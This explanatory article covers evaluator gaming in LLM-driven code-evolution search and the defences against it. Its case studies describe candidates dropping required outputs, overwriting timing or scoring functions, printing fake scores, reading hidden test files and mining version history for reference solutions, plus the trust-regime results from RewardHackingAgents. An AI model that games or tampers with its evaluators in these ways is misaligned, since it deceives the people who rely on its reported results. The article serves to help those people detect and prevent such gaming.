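# Evaluator gaming in automated search: how candidates exploit tests, and which defences work

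## How automated search works and how a score parts from its goal

In automated search, a computer generates many possible solutions, scores each one and keeps the best. Each proposed solution, called a *candidate*, may be a program, a prompt for a language model, a trained model or a strategy. The *evaluator* gives each candidate a numerical score, and may be scoring code, a fixed set of test cases or a second language model acting as judge. Engineers evolved designs this way long before language models existed. In current systems, a large language model (LLM) usually writes the candidates, and the search can run for hundreds or thousands of rounds without a person reading any candidate.

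The search relies on the evaluator's score, which is supposed to track what the search's designers want. *Evaluator gaming* is a rise in the score that comes from a flaw or regularity in the evaluator rather than from progress toward the designers' goal. The term does not imply intent by the candidate or the model that wrote it.

### The loop

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is a useful example of how automated search works. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user supplies a description of the problem, a first program (typically a naive one), and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, an LLM then takes some of the better programs found so far and writes altered versions. The evaluator runs and scores each version, and each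 new round starts from the higher-scoring versions of the last.

The smallest version of this loop is the (1+1) search, which has one incumbent and one challenger per round and keeps the better. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, used it to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Write $c_k$ for the challenger in round $k$, $c^*_k$ for the incumbent after that round, and $S$ for the score. The rule is then

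$$c^*_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } S(c_k) > S(c^*_{k-1}) \\ c^*_{k-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Larger systems keep a population of programs, often split into separate "islands" so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. They also pass error messages and timings back to the LLM. It is not clear how much these additions help. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system, with a simple method that draws programs independently from an LLM and keeps the best. On a budget of $20 per problem, the simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. A variant that also showed the LLM a random handful of earlier working programs did so on six. All these methods end by picking the highest score, and that step is enough to produce all the gaming discussed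 below.

By 2026 people were using such loops well outside mathematics. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies one to code that computes on encrypted data. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open-source systems on ten problems from computer-systems research. The systems were ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve (a reimplementation of AlphaEvolve's core) and GEPA (a prompt optimiser that revises its prompts through written reflection on past results). In one case OpenEvolve found a way to spread a model's work across GPUs that ran 13 times faster than the best-known baseline, at a cost of $15 or less. Automated research agents use the same kind of loop. AIDE, for example, searches for machine-learning code that does well in Kaggle data-science competitions, and Gallego counts Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch among the loops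 that optimise programs by their measured score.

### The proxy score and the goal

The *proxy score*, $S$ in the formula above, is the number the search maximises. The *goal* is what the designers want. Sometimes the two nearly coincide. In the circle-packing problem, for example, the task is to fit a given number of circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A short program can check that no circles overlap or extend outside the square, and then add up the radii.

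The gap between score and goal is wider for a GPU kernel. The goal is a kernel that is correct and fast at every setting a user might choose, but the proxy score comes from a few settings on one machine. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper that used AlphaEvolve, warns that the system optimises whatever objective the scoring harness measures.

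A piece of bookkeeping helps here. Suppose that a candidate's measured score splits into four parts:

$$S(c) = G(c) + T(c) + F(c) + \varepsilon$$

$G$ is the candidate's real merit, $T$ is the advantage it gets from peculiarities of the test cases, $F$ is the advantage it gets from errors in the scoring, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. Real scores may not be a simple sum of these terms, but each term is a separate reason a score can rise.

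A rise in $G$ is real progress, while a rise in $\varepsilon$ is *selection luck*. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be one that the noise pushed up. Gideoni and colleagues saw this in searches for LLM workflows, where the winners were less accurate when re-evaluated on the same questions. A deterministic evaluator leaves little room for such luck.

A rise in $T$ is overfitting to the test cases. The evaluator's verdicts are correct, since the candidate does get those cases right, but the cases no longer represent the task. In Gallego's kernel experiments, overfitted code often detected which configuration it was running on.

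With $F$, the verdict itself is false. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" of this kind in their work with AlphaEvolve. Some of their problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can only check it at finitely many points. A function that dips below zero between those points passes the check even though it violates the requirement.

The practical difference lies in which repair makes the gain disappear.

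| Why the score rose | Score the same candidate again on the same tests | Score it on new test cases | Correct the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real progress | gain stays | gain stays | gain stays |
| Selection luck | gain shrinks | gain shrinks | shrinks, as with any fresh measurement |
| Overfitting to the test cases | gain stays | gain shrinks | gain stays |
| Scoring flaw | gain stays | gain usually stays | gain shrinks |

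Most winners will be mixtures. A kernel can contain a real improvement and a special case for the benchmark in the same twenty lines.

### Ten inputs and a lookup table

Suppose the task is to decide whether a whole number is prime, and the evaluator uses ten fixed inputs: the primes 2, 11, 29, 53 and 97, and the non-primes 9, 15, 49, 91 and 121. The incumbent is a program that tries dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7. It gives the right answer for every number from 2 to 120 but fails on 121, which is 11 times 11, so it scores 90%.

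The challenger is a table of the ten inputs and their answers. It scores 100% but has no entry for any other number. Under the (1+1) rule, the table replaces the program.

Suppose the next challenger is the old program, repaired so that it also tries dividing by 11. It scores 100% too, but a tie does not beat the incumbent, so the table stays. No later candidate can replace the table either, because no score is above 100%.

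Random search can fill the table with correct answers without anyone entering them. Suppose the first table has "not prime" in all ten entries, which scores 50%, and each challenger is the incumbent with one randomly chosen entry flipped. Flipping a wrong entry raises the score, so the rule keeps that change, and it discards any flip that lowers the score. With five wrong entries, the chance of picking one is 5 in 10, then 4 in 10 after the first is corrected, and so on. The expected number of rounds to a perfect table is 10/5 + 10/4 + 10/3 + 10/2 + 10/1, or about 23. The proposer is a random number generator with no access to the answers and no information about primes.

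### Why no intent is needed

The mechanism in the example requires only that candidates differ in $T$ or $F$ as well as in $G$, that the evaluator counts those differences, and that the loop keeps the higher total. The rule compares totals, so it cannot distinguish a gain in $G$ from a gain in $T$ or $F$. It is enough for an LLM that writes candidates to occasionally produce one that suits the test, for whatever reason. Tuning code for a common case is ordinary engineering practice, so such candidates will not be rare. Feedback strengthens the effect because it includes timings only for the measured settings, which pulls the next proposal towards them.

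Gallego's experiments are the most direct recent evidence. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) proposed kernels in a (1+1) loop. No prompt asked them to game anything, and the loop never showed them a measurement from the held-out setting. The winners still repeatedly contained code tuned only to the measured settings. Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone produces gaming. The set-up does not quite establish this, because the models' written reasoning sometimes mentions the benchmark's sizes, so they were not always blind to what the test contained. Gaming was also not the usual outcome. Of the 53 wins, 37 carried over to the held-out setting, although four of those 37 had special code for a held-out setting that the task description had disclosed.

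Older experiments are cleaner evidence that selection alone is enough to produce gaming, because they involved no language model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolved programs and simulated creatures, typically by random variation. In 1994 Karl Sims scored virtual creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He wanted walkers but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Peter Krcah wanted jumpers and scored the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, which rewarded motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and the next winners were long poles with a heavy top that toppled and swung their foot into the air. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, worked on a broken sorting program whose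 tests checked only that the output was in order. The winning repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another GenProg experiment, a candidate deleted the files holding the correct outputs, and the test function then gave full marks to it and every other candidate.

The same collection also has cases where the fault lay in the test data rather than the scoring. In an experiment on learning, simulated agents were supposed to find out which objects were food and which were poison, but the two always alternated. The winning networks ignored nearly all their sensory input and reversed their last response. Charles Ofria tried to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, and measured the copying rate in a separate test environment with fixed inputs. The surviving lineages stopped copying on exactly those inputs. Lehman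 and colleagues remark that a loophole is often functionally simpler than the intended behaviour, which fits these cases well, since falling takes less machinery than walking. The collection doesn't show how common such cases are, because the editors chose the best stories from 90 submissions to a call for surprises.

By 2026, some developers treated evaluator gaming as a routine problem. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a search loop with a separate stage, between scoring and storage, in which a second agent rejects programs that exploit the evaluation function.

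### Where the gains of coding agents come from

Finding out which of the four terms produced a final score requires looking inside the runs. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, did this on a fairly large scale. Their dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX) on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems. It contains 10,672 programs with their scores, parents and prompts.

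Much of the activity is small adjustment. An LLM sorted every edit into nine types, and the most common was a change to numerical settings. The edits most likely to raise the score were rarer: adding or removing an outside software library (odds of improvement 3.58 times those of other edits), making the same computation more efficient (1.61 times) and replacing a core part of the algorithm (1.55 times). The first figure deserves some caution because it rests on 104 edits and concerns the only edit type for which the LLM's labels reportedly failed their check against a human's. In the median run, about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. This result is firmer because it needs only text comparison.

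Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much tuning alone could achieve. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs, froze their structure, and let a standard tuning method (Bayesian optimisation) adjust the numerical settings, with 24 calls to the evaluator per program. Of the 15 programs they compared with the final best score from the same run, 13 equalled or beat it after tuning. On one geometry problem, the full run had reached 0.521 and tuning reached 0.886. The gains are real, since a better arrangement of points is better however one finds it, but a rising score does not necessarily mean that the search has discovered a new algorithm.

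The contest problems bear more directly on gaming because they have a private test set. The paper re-scored 30 pairings of system and problem on it. In nine, both the public and private scores rose over the run. In another nine, the public score rose and the private score fell, and in the remaining twelve the private score did not change. The paper states that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by its own counts three did. Some of the falls are only one to three rating points and could be noise, but three are large. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private score fell by 1,610 points, and OpenEvolve's private score rose by 1,606 points on the same problem. Re-scoring on a private test set both changes the test cases and takes a fresh measurement, so these figures cannot separate overfitting from selection luck.

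## Checking every field and element of the output

A common scoring flaw is checking only part of what a candidate returns. GenProg's tests, for example, accepted an empty list as correctly sorted. In 2026 researchers found similar gaps in benchmarks that the field already used to rank search systems.

### One transaction out of a hundred

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, wanted to know how far the results of a search depend on its budget. They ran three search strategies (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with forty independent runs of each strategy, called seeds, and 200 iterations per seed. In one of the tasks, transaction scheduling, a candidate program decides the order in which a system processes a batch of transactions. The aim is a short *makespan*, the time from the start of the batch to the end of its last transaction. For a makespan $M$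 the score is

$$S = \frac{10^6}{1 + M}$$

Each of the three workloads has 100 transactions. Before computing the score, the evaluator checks that the returned sequence is a permutation of the indices it contains. Any list without repeats passes this check, even a list with one entry, because the evaluator never compares the list with the 100 transactions in the workload. The score depends only on how short the makespan is, so leaving out a transaction can raise it without penalty.

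| Strategy | Transactions scheduled by its best program | Makespan | Best score, forty seeds | Average score, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 | 4,255 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 | 4,229 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 | 4,766 |

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction in each workload and skipped the other 99, and its score was more than four times any earlier result. OpenEvolve's best program completed two of the workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third. EvoX's best program was the only one that scheduled every transaction, and it ranked last. Because the task draws its workload at random, Oved and colleagues had re-evaluated the best program of every seed to remove noise. The false scores remained, as one would expect when the flaw is in the scoring.

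Two of AdaEvolve's forty seeds ended in the one-transaction program. A single seed drawn from those forty would have had a 5% chance of producing it, and three seeds about a 15% chance. Published comparisons usually use one to three seeds, so most would not have revealed the flaw.

The one-seed averages are also unreliable, because they include the two exploiting seeds among the forty. If both scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 seeds averaged about 3,900, which is below both rivals. Its first place among single runs would then come entirely from two programs that skipped almost all of the work. The paper also reports that AdaEvolve's results on this task peak at 40 iterations, and advises using the rest of the budget for more seeds. Most likely, both exploiting seeds had found the shortcut by then, in which case the peak is little reason to schedule runs that way.

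Oved and colleagues left the false scores in their tables to keep the results comparable with earlier work, and they argue that the episode supports running many seeds. Many seeds did expose the flaw, but 8,000 proposals per strategy is a lot of search to find one missing comparison.

### The same gap in other evaluators

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), which lets a coding agent run its own search, reports two more cases that its developers found when porting existing benchmarks. In one task, LLM-SQL, a candidate rearranges a table before a language model reads it row by row. The model can reuse earlier work when a new row begins with text it has already processed, so a good arrangement puts similar rows next to each other. The evaluator measured this reuse but never checked that the returned table was a rearrangement of the original. One candidate discarded the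 input and returned a single long row, repeated as many times as the table had rows, so that every row after the first completely matched the one before it. This candidate scored 0.994, while the best valid arrangement scored 0.737.

In the signal-processing task, a candidate cleans up a noisy signal, and the score rewards smoothness and correlation with a hidden clean version. The evaluator did not enforce the output's length, and a candidate that returned only two samples scored 0.9259. With two samples, the correlation coefficient can only be +1 or −1 (unless one of the series is flat), and the slope cannot reverse without a third point. Two parts of the score were therefore very easy to earn. When Farahbakhsh and colleagues enforced the length and reran all five search systems, AgentDiscover's lead over the next best system shrank from 0.103 to 0.016. Each entry comes from a single run,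 so a lead of 0.016 is weak evidence that AgentDiscover is better.

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in their own evaluator in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token of a prompt. For long prompts, this KV cache can use more memory than the model's weights. An eviction policy chooses which tokens' entries to keep. The search evolved policies as short programs that return the positions to keep, and the evaluator measured how well the model then performed on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks.

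At 88% compression, a policy may keep only 12% of the tokens. Two policies from a batch of four runs scored 95.6 at that setting, while the same model with its full cache scored 95.7. The researchers found this suspicious, inspected the tokens, and discovered that both policies kept all of them. An edit had removed the last selection step, which cuts the ranked list down to the budget, and the evaluator did not count the tokens each policy returned.

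The flawed evaluator had given the two policies the same score, but with that step restored they scored 68.2 and 27.0. The higher score is close to the 69.2 that ChunkKV, an existing hand-designed method, got at the same setting. The best policy in the study scored 84.6.

In a longer run in the same study, such a flaw disrupted the search itself. At iteration 1073 the leading program scored 90.7 at 83% compression, within about half a point of the study's best policy. At iteration 1264 a program that kept every token scored 95.6 and took the lead. The search did not retain the earlier program's lineage, and Poudel and colleagues had to go back to iteration 1073 for a result they could report. The edit responsible was in a part of the file that comments marked as off limits, but the search software did not enforce the restriction.

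A near-perfect score attracts attention, but a smaller gain could easily pass for a better algorithm. OpenEvolve's incomplete schedule beat EvoX's complete one by only 13%. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report a score of 4,651 for their own system on transaction scheduling, and they don't include that task's evaluator in their list of flawed ones. They describe the list as a set of recurring patterns, not an exhaustive audit. Their version of the evaluator may well have been sound, but a score of 4,651 could come from either a complete schedule or one missing a few dozen transactions.

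### What a complete check compares

All four evaluators took the required size or contents from the candidate's own output, when they should have taken them from the task. A *complete-field identity check* compares every field and element of an output with what the task requires, rather than checking only a subset, a count or a summary. This term is not standard. Oved and colleagues write about a missing "coverage check", Poudel and colleagues about "output contracts", and Farahbakhsh and colleagues about "incomplete output validation".

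Suppose the task is to reorder a table with four rows, A, A, B and C. The table below shows how far some possible outputs get through the checks.

| Returned rows | Anything returned? | Four rows? | Every distinct row present? | Same rows, with repeats counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | no | no |
| B, A | yes | no | no | no |
| A, A, A, A | yes | yes | no | no |
| A, B, B, C | yes | yes | yes | no |
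| C, A, B, A | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The third output is the LLM-SQL exploit in miniature (except that the real candidate did not even use a row from the input), and it passes a test of length. The fourth has the right length and leaves no distinct row out, but it has swapped an A for a second B. Rejecting it requires counting. If $n_{\text{in}}(r)$ is the number of times row $r$ occurs in the input and $n_{\text{out}}(r)$ the number of times it occurs in the output, the requirement is

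$$n_{\text{out}}(r) = n_{\text{in}}(r) \quad \text{for every row } r.$$

A program can test whether two tables match by sorting both and comparing them line by line, which takes very little compute compared with a call to a language model. Every field in each row has to match, because a candidate could otherwise pass by keeping the identifiers and blanking out the rest.

An output that passes the test in the last column of the table also passes the others, because counts that agree for every row also add up to the same length. The weaker tests still help a developer find out what went wrong, and sometimes no stronger test is available. In the signal-processing task, for example, the output is supposed to differ from the input, so the evaluator cannot require particular contents in advance, but it can check the number of samples.

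The check should also cover resource limits. In the KV-cache case, the policies produced excellent answers but used eight times the memory the task allowed. A program that needs ten times the allowed time has likewise failed the task, however good its answer is.

If a log stores a cryptographic hash of each program beside its score, anyone can check that a published program is the one that earned the score by recomputing its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a number of fixed length, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the number. AgentDiscover identifies every candidate by the SHA-256 hash of its program text, and its server makes its own copy of the program and scores the copy. The check is worth doing because a small edit can change the score substantially. One of the KV-cache policies exists in two versions that differ by a few characters, and they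 score 95.6 and 68.2.

A matching hash shows only that the program is the same, not that its output was correct. The same program can earn different scores under an old and a corrected evaluator, so the record should also identify the evaluator and its inputs. Poudel and colleagues key their reproduction code to the random seed, the configuration and the code's hash. All these checks assume that the candidate cannot alter the code that performs them.

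### Nearly right outputs

An evaluator that checks every field still has to combine the results into a score, and an average can hide many errors. Keerthana and Gupta (2026), in *CLAIRE*, tested several methods of filling in healthcare administration forms. They measured field accuracy, the share of expected fields with the correct final value. They also measured episode success, which requires every expected field to match the answer key and the finished form to break no validation rule. The expected fields include those that appear only after a particular answer to an earlier question.

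| Method, on clean records | Field accuracy | Episode success |
|---|---|---|
| Match exact field identifiers | 0.705 | 0.389 |
| Match visible labels | 0.784 | 0.150 |
| CLAIRE without its form schema | 0.857 | 0.200 |
| Fill the whole form in one step | 0.941 | 0.518 |

The method that filled the form in one step got 94% of fields right but completed only about half of the forms correctly. Its completion rate for conditional fields was 0.518, the same as its success rate on whole forms, which suggests that it failed mostly on forms where it missed a field revealed by an earlier answer. The two measures also rank the methods differently, which matters more for a search. Matching exact identifiers has the lowest field accuracy of the four methods but the second-highest success rate. A loop that maximised field accuracy would discard it in favour of methods that complete half as many forms.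 The forms were synthetic and came from fixed templates, so the gap may be a different size on real forms.

If each of $n$ elements is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole output is right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per element, an output with 100 elements is fully correct about 37% of the time.

All-or-nothing scoring can hinder a search, however, because when almost every candidate scores zero, the scores don't show which ones are closer to a solution. Georgiev and colleagues found that a continuous score sometimes guides AlphaEvolve better. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, a score based on the distances between the cylinders was faster and more successful than one that counted touching pairs and rejected every illegal arrangement.

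A search should use partial credit for guidance and the complete check for acceptance. The same paper illustrates why the two must stay separate. For $k$ from 3 to 6, any $2^{k-2}+1$ points in the plane, with no three on a line, are known to include the corners of a convex polygon with $k$ sides. Whether this holds for larger $k$ is open, and a single set of points without such a polygon would refute it. AlphaEvolve found sets with exactly one such polygon for every $k$ it tried, up to 8. These sets are nearly perfect by partial credit, but they are not counterexamples because each still contains a polygon.

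A score can also give partial credit in a way that no candidate can exploit. In another problem, Georgiev and colleagues searched for a large set of whole numbers between 1 and $N$ in which every pair obeys a certain rule. They scored a set $A$ by $|A|/N$ minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The first term cannot exceed 1 and each bad pair subtracts a full point, so only a valid set can score above zero. Poudel and colleagues were stricter and recorded a breach of the output contract as "invalid output" instead of low quality, so such a program could not outrank valid ones however well it did on the benchmark.

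### Exact identities

Mathematical formulas are a special case, because a formula has infinitely many values and no evaluator can compare them all. Suppose a candidate has to simplify a polynomial, and the evaluator compares its answer with the original at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$ and $5$. The answer may differ from the original by

$$D(x) = (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)(x-5).$$

This difference is zero at all five test points, so the wrong answer passes. At $x = 6$ it is off by 120.

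Random test points solve most of the problem. A non-zero polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable has at most $d$ roots. If the evaluator draws $x$ at random from a set $S$ after the candidate has committed to its answer, a wrong answer passes with probability at most $d/|S|$. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends the bound to any number of variables. For a non-zero polynomial $D$ of total degree $d$ over a field, and values $r_1, \dots, r_n$ drawn independently and uniformly from a finite subset $S$ of that field,

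$$\Pr[D(r_1, \dots, r_n) = 0] \le \frac{d}{|S|}.$$

With the polynomial above and a million possible values, the chance of a false pass is at most 5 in a million. Three independent draws reduce that bound to about $10^{-16}$. The bound holds only if the arithmetic is exact and the candidate could not have predicted the points. Expanding both formulas and comparing every coefficient eliminates the chance of a false pass, but the expansion can be enormous. For example, the product $(x_1+y_1)(x_2+y_2)\cdots(x_n+y_n)$ has $n$ short factors but expands to $2^n$ terms.

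Over a finite field, even testing every point may not distinguish a nonzero polynomial from zero. In arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, Fermat's little theorem states that $x^p = x$ for every $x$, so the polynomial $x^p - x$ is zero at all $p$ points despite having nonzero coefficients. For $p = 5$, its values at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 0, 30, 240 and 1,020, all multiples of 5. This is consistent with the lemma, which gives a bound of 1 for degree $p$ and a set of $p$ points, and so rules nothing out. An evaluator can instead compare coefficients or draw its points from a larger field that contains the original one. In the field with $p^2$ elements, $x^p - x$ is zero at only $p$ of them, so a random point shows that it is nonzero with probability $1 - 1/p$. If the task depends only on values modulo $p$, however, $x^p - x$ and zero are the same function and the candidate should pass.

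Georgiev and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used AlphaEvolve to look for Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) over finite fields. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such a set for many different primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then derived formulas for the size of the sets, and the mathematicians compared the formulas with the actual sizes at several primes. One formula in three dimensions was a cubic in $p$. If they had known beforehand that the size must be a cubic, agreement at four primes would have proved the formula. They did not know this, so agreement at any number of primes was only evidence. In one instance they used another system, AlphaProof, to turn Deep Think's argument into a proof that a computer could check line by line. In four dimensions there was no exact formula to compare, and they checked the proof by hand. *Evolving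 Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) also gives mathematicians the job of turning a pattern on a finite test set into a general statement, since AlphaEvolve does not do this.

### Tolerances

Many evaluators cannot require exact equality, because computers usually store real numbers with limited precision. They accept any answer that is close enough, and a search will find answers that pass for the wrong reason. The project's blog post *math discovery at scale* says AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's verification code. Its examples are degenerate solutions and overly forgiving scoring of approximate ones. Georgiev and colleagues describe several repairs, each of which relies on knowing how the approximation fails.

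One problem is to find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The evaluator has to measure how far the four distances are from equal. If four vertices sit within a distance $s$ of one another, their distances to any other vertex differ by at most $s$, so a candidate can make the error arbitrarily small by squeezing the four together. The team scaled every polygon to the same overall size and divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so squeezing vertices together now makes the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

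The cylinder problem had a different weakness. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch exactly when the distance between their axes is 2. For axes through points $a$ and $b$ with directions $u$ and $v$, that distance is

$$\frac{|(a-b)\cdot(u \times v)|}{|u \times v|}.$$

When the axes are nearly parallel, $u \times v$ is close to zero, and the formula divides one tiny number by another, so rounding errors can dominate the result. The points where nearly parallel axes come closest also tend to be very far away. The team therefore required all the contacts to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.

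For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the total squared error to about $10^{-23}$, and other mathematicians have separately proved that seven such cylinders exist. For eight, the error never fell below 0.003. An evaluator with a tolerance of 0.01 would have accepted the eight cylinders as a solution to an open problem.

Some checks can avoid tolerances altogether. To count how often points lie on lines, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so that a computer could test exactly whether a point lies on a line. The search therefore can never find arrangements that do not exist on a whole-number grid. In the convex-polygon problem with $k$ sides, they gave a score of minus infinity whenever two points were too close together or three points formed too thin a triangle. That rule could also exclude a genuine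 solution, but missing one is much less embarrassing than reporting a false discovery.

### Valid outputs and bad metrics

Many tasks have more than one right output. Thousands of different schedules may be acceptable, for example, so an evaluator cannot compare a schedule with an answer key. It has to test properties instead, such as whether every transaction appears once, and whoever writes the evaluator has to think of all of them. Running the scheduling evaluator on a deliberately faulty schedule, such as one with a single transaction missing, would have exposed the gap in its checks before any search began.

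A check can also be too strict. The best KV-cache policy in the study by Poudel and colleagues keeps or discards tokens in blocks of 20. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens at 88% compression, the budget is 491 tokens, but a policy that works in blocks can keep only 480 or 500. A rule requiring exactly 491 would have rejected the study's main result. For such policies, the evaluator requires positions that are unique, in range and not empty, with the same number kept for every prompt in a batch, and leaves that number to the block selector. As written, these conditions would allow a policy that keeps every token, so the evaluator relies on the selector to enforce the budget. A limit of the budget plus one block would be safer.

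Even a complete check of the output does not fix a flawed metric. In the signal-processing task, the score penalises changes of direction, including those in the true signal. The exact clean signal scores only 0.727, and an output that is too smooth can beat it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues left this part of the metric unchanged so that their scores would stay comparable with earlier work. After they corrected the length check, all five search systems still scored higher than the clean signal, between 0.7286 and 0.7948.

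## Keeping candidates away from the scorer and the answers

A complete check of the output is worth little if the candidate can rewrite the check or look up the answers. Candidates have gained this access in three ways. Some ran in the same process (a running program with its own memory) as the scoring code and could change that code or its measurements. Some could open the files that held the private test data. Others printed their test inputs, and the evaluator passed the printed text back to the search, where later candidates could use it.

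### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced in February 2025. It was an LLM-driven evolutionary search that turned code for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into kernels for NVIDIA GPUs. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), it had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing the output of a previous PyTorch run. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits a Twitter user with finding that some of the kernels were bogus. Sakana then admitted that the search had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company apologised and promised to revise the paper.

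*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a flaw of this type in KernelBench, the standard benchmark for the task. KernelBench ran the candidate immediately after the PyTorch reference, and the candidate's output went into memory that still held the reference's answer. A kernel that filled in only 10 of 1,000 numbers could pass, because the other 990 were already correct. The fix was to run the candidate first. Sakana's statement is too brief to show whether this was the same flaw, but the two descriptions are consistent.

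A candidate that shares a process with the scorer can also tamper with the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from its agents, or 14.5% of the total. Of these, 134 had replaced the functions that measure running time. Another 67 stored the right answers during the correctness check and replayed them during the timing runs, which works only if the candidate keeps its memory between the two phases and receives the same inputs in both. The benchmark caught these kernels with run-time checks and an LLM that read the code.

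### Separating the processes

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found the same weakness in four of the tasks they ported for AgentDiscover. On the signal-processing task, one candidate replaced the evaluator's correlation function with one that returned a billion, and scored 200 million. Another printed a score of its own in the evaluator's format and exited, and the evaluator accepted it. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so a range check would have stopped the first candidate, but not one whose function returned exactly 1.

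In their repaired version, the candidate runs in its own process and passes only its proposed solution to a second process, which checks it and computes the score. The format of the solution also matters. On the LLM-SQL task, the candidate returned its table as a Python "pickle", a file format that can run the sender's code when the receiver opens it. A candidate could therefore have run its own code inside the scoring process. The repaired evaluator accepts only the data types it expects.

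### Private files and printed inputs

Many large language models contain sub-networks called experts. In the EPLB task, a candidate decides which GPU holds each expert, so that no GPU gets too much of the work. The evaluator scores each placement on the next recorded workload, which a good candidate has to predict unless it can read the recording.

AgentDiscover's coding agent worked in a sandbox (a closed environment) that blocked the workload file, but the programs it submitted ran outside the sandbox, where they could read the file. With the recording to read, candidates reached a balance score of 0.44, up from 0.25. Rejecting programs that contained certain forbidden words failed to prevent this, because a program can put together a file path without containing any of them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues solved the problem by giving candidate processes only the public inputs, with an empty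 directory in place of the private files.

Another leak on the same task needed no file access. The evaluator sent the agent whatever a candidate printed as feedback, and it replayed the same workloads in the same order every time. Candidates printed their inputs, and later candidates hard-coded the answers. In the strongest run, this raised the score from 0.153, the best result without the leak, to 0.201. (The two leaks have different starting scores, so their gains are not comparable.) Checking which files each program opened would not have revealed this leak, because the candidate that printed the inputs was allowed to read them and the one that used the answers read nothing private.

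The repaired evaluator withholds printed output and error messages from the search. Error messages help an LLM fix broken programs, but losing them matters less in AgentDiscover than it would elsewhere, because the agent can run a candidate on public inputs in its own sandbox and read the errors there. The search still receives the score, and repeated scores also leak information, though more slowly.

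AgentDiscover takes two further precautions that take little effort. Before any candidate exists, the server downloads hidden data into a cache that no agent can see. It then scores candidates in a container without network access. Two of the supported set-ups cannot switch the network off, but the published experiments used one that can.

Answers can also sit in files that people don't usually think of as test data. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a sudden jump in a model's results on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The task environments still contained each project's version history, and the agent had found the reference solution in it. Poolside's developers noticed because the jump was large and appeared on only one benchmark. A leak that helped on only a few tasks would have been much harder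 to spot.

### Four trust regimes

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured the effect of each barrier on its own. Their agents do machine-learning engineering in a folder that holds the training script, evaluation script and data, and they may edit any file in it. The benchmark separates two ways of cheating: *evaluator tampering*, where the agent changes the code that computes or reports the score, and *train/test leakage*, where the training code reads held-out test data.

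The benchmark checks for tampering by comparing the evaluation script's hash with the original hash, and the reported score with one from a reference scorer. It checks for leakage by logging the files that the training code opens. It switches these two defences on or off in four "trust regimes". The table gives the results of scripted attacks that tried both routes.

| Regime | Which evaluator sets the score | Can training code read test data? | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
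|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | the agent's editable copy | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator locked | an untouched outside copy | yes | 0% | 100% |
| Test data denied | the agent's editable copy | no | 100% | 0% |
| Fully locked | an untouched outside copy | no | 0% | 0% |

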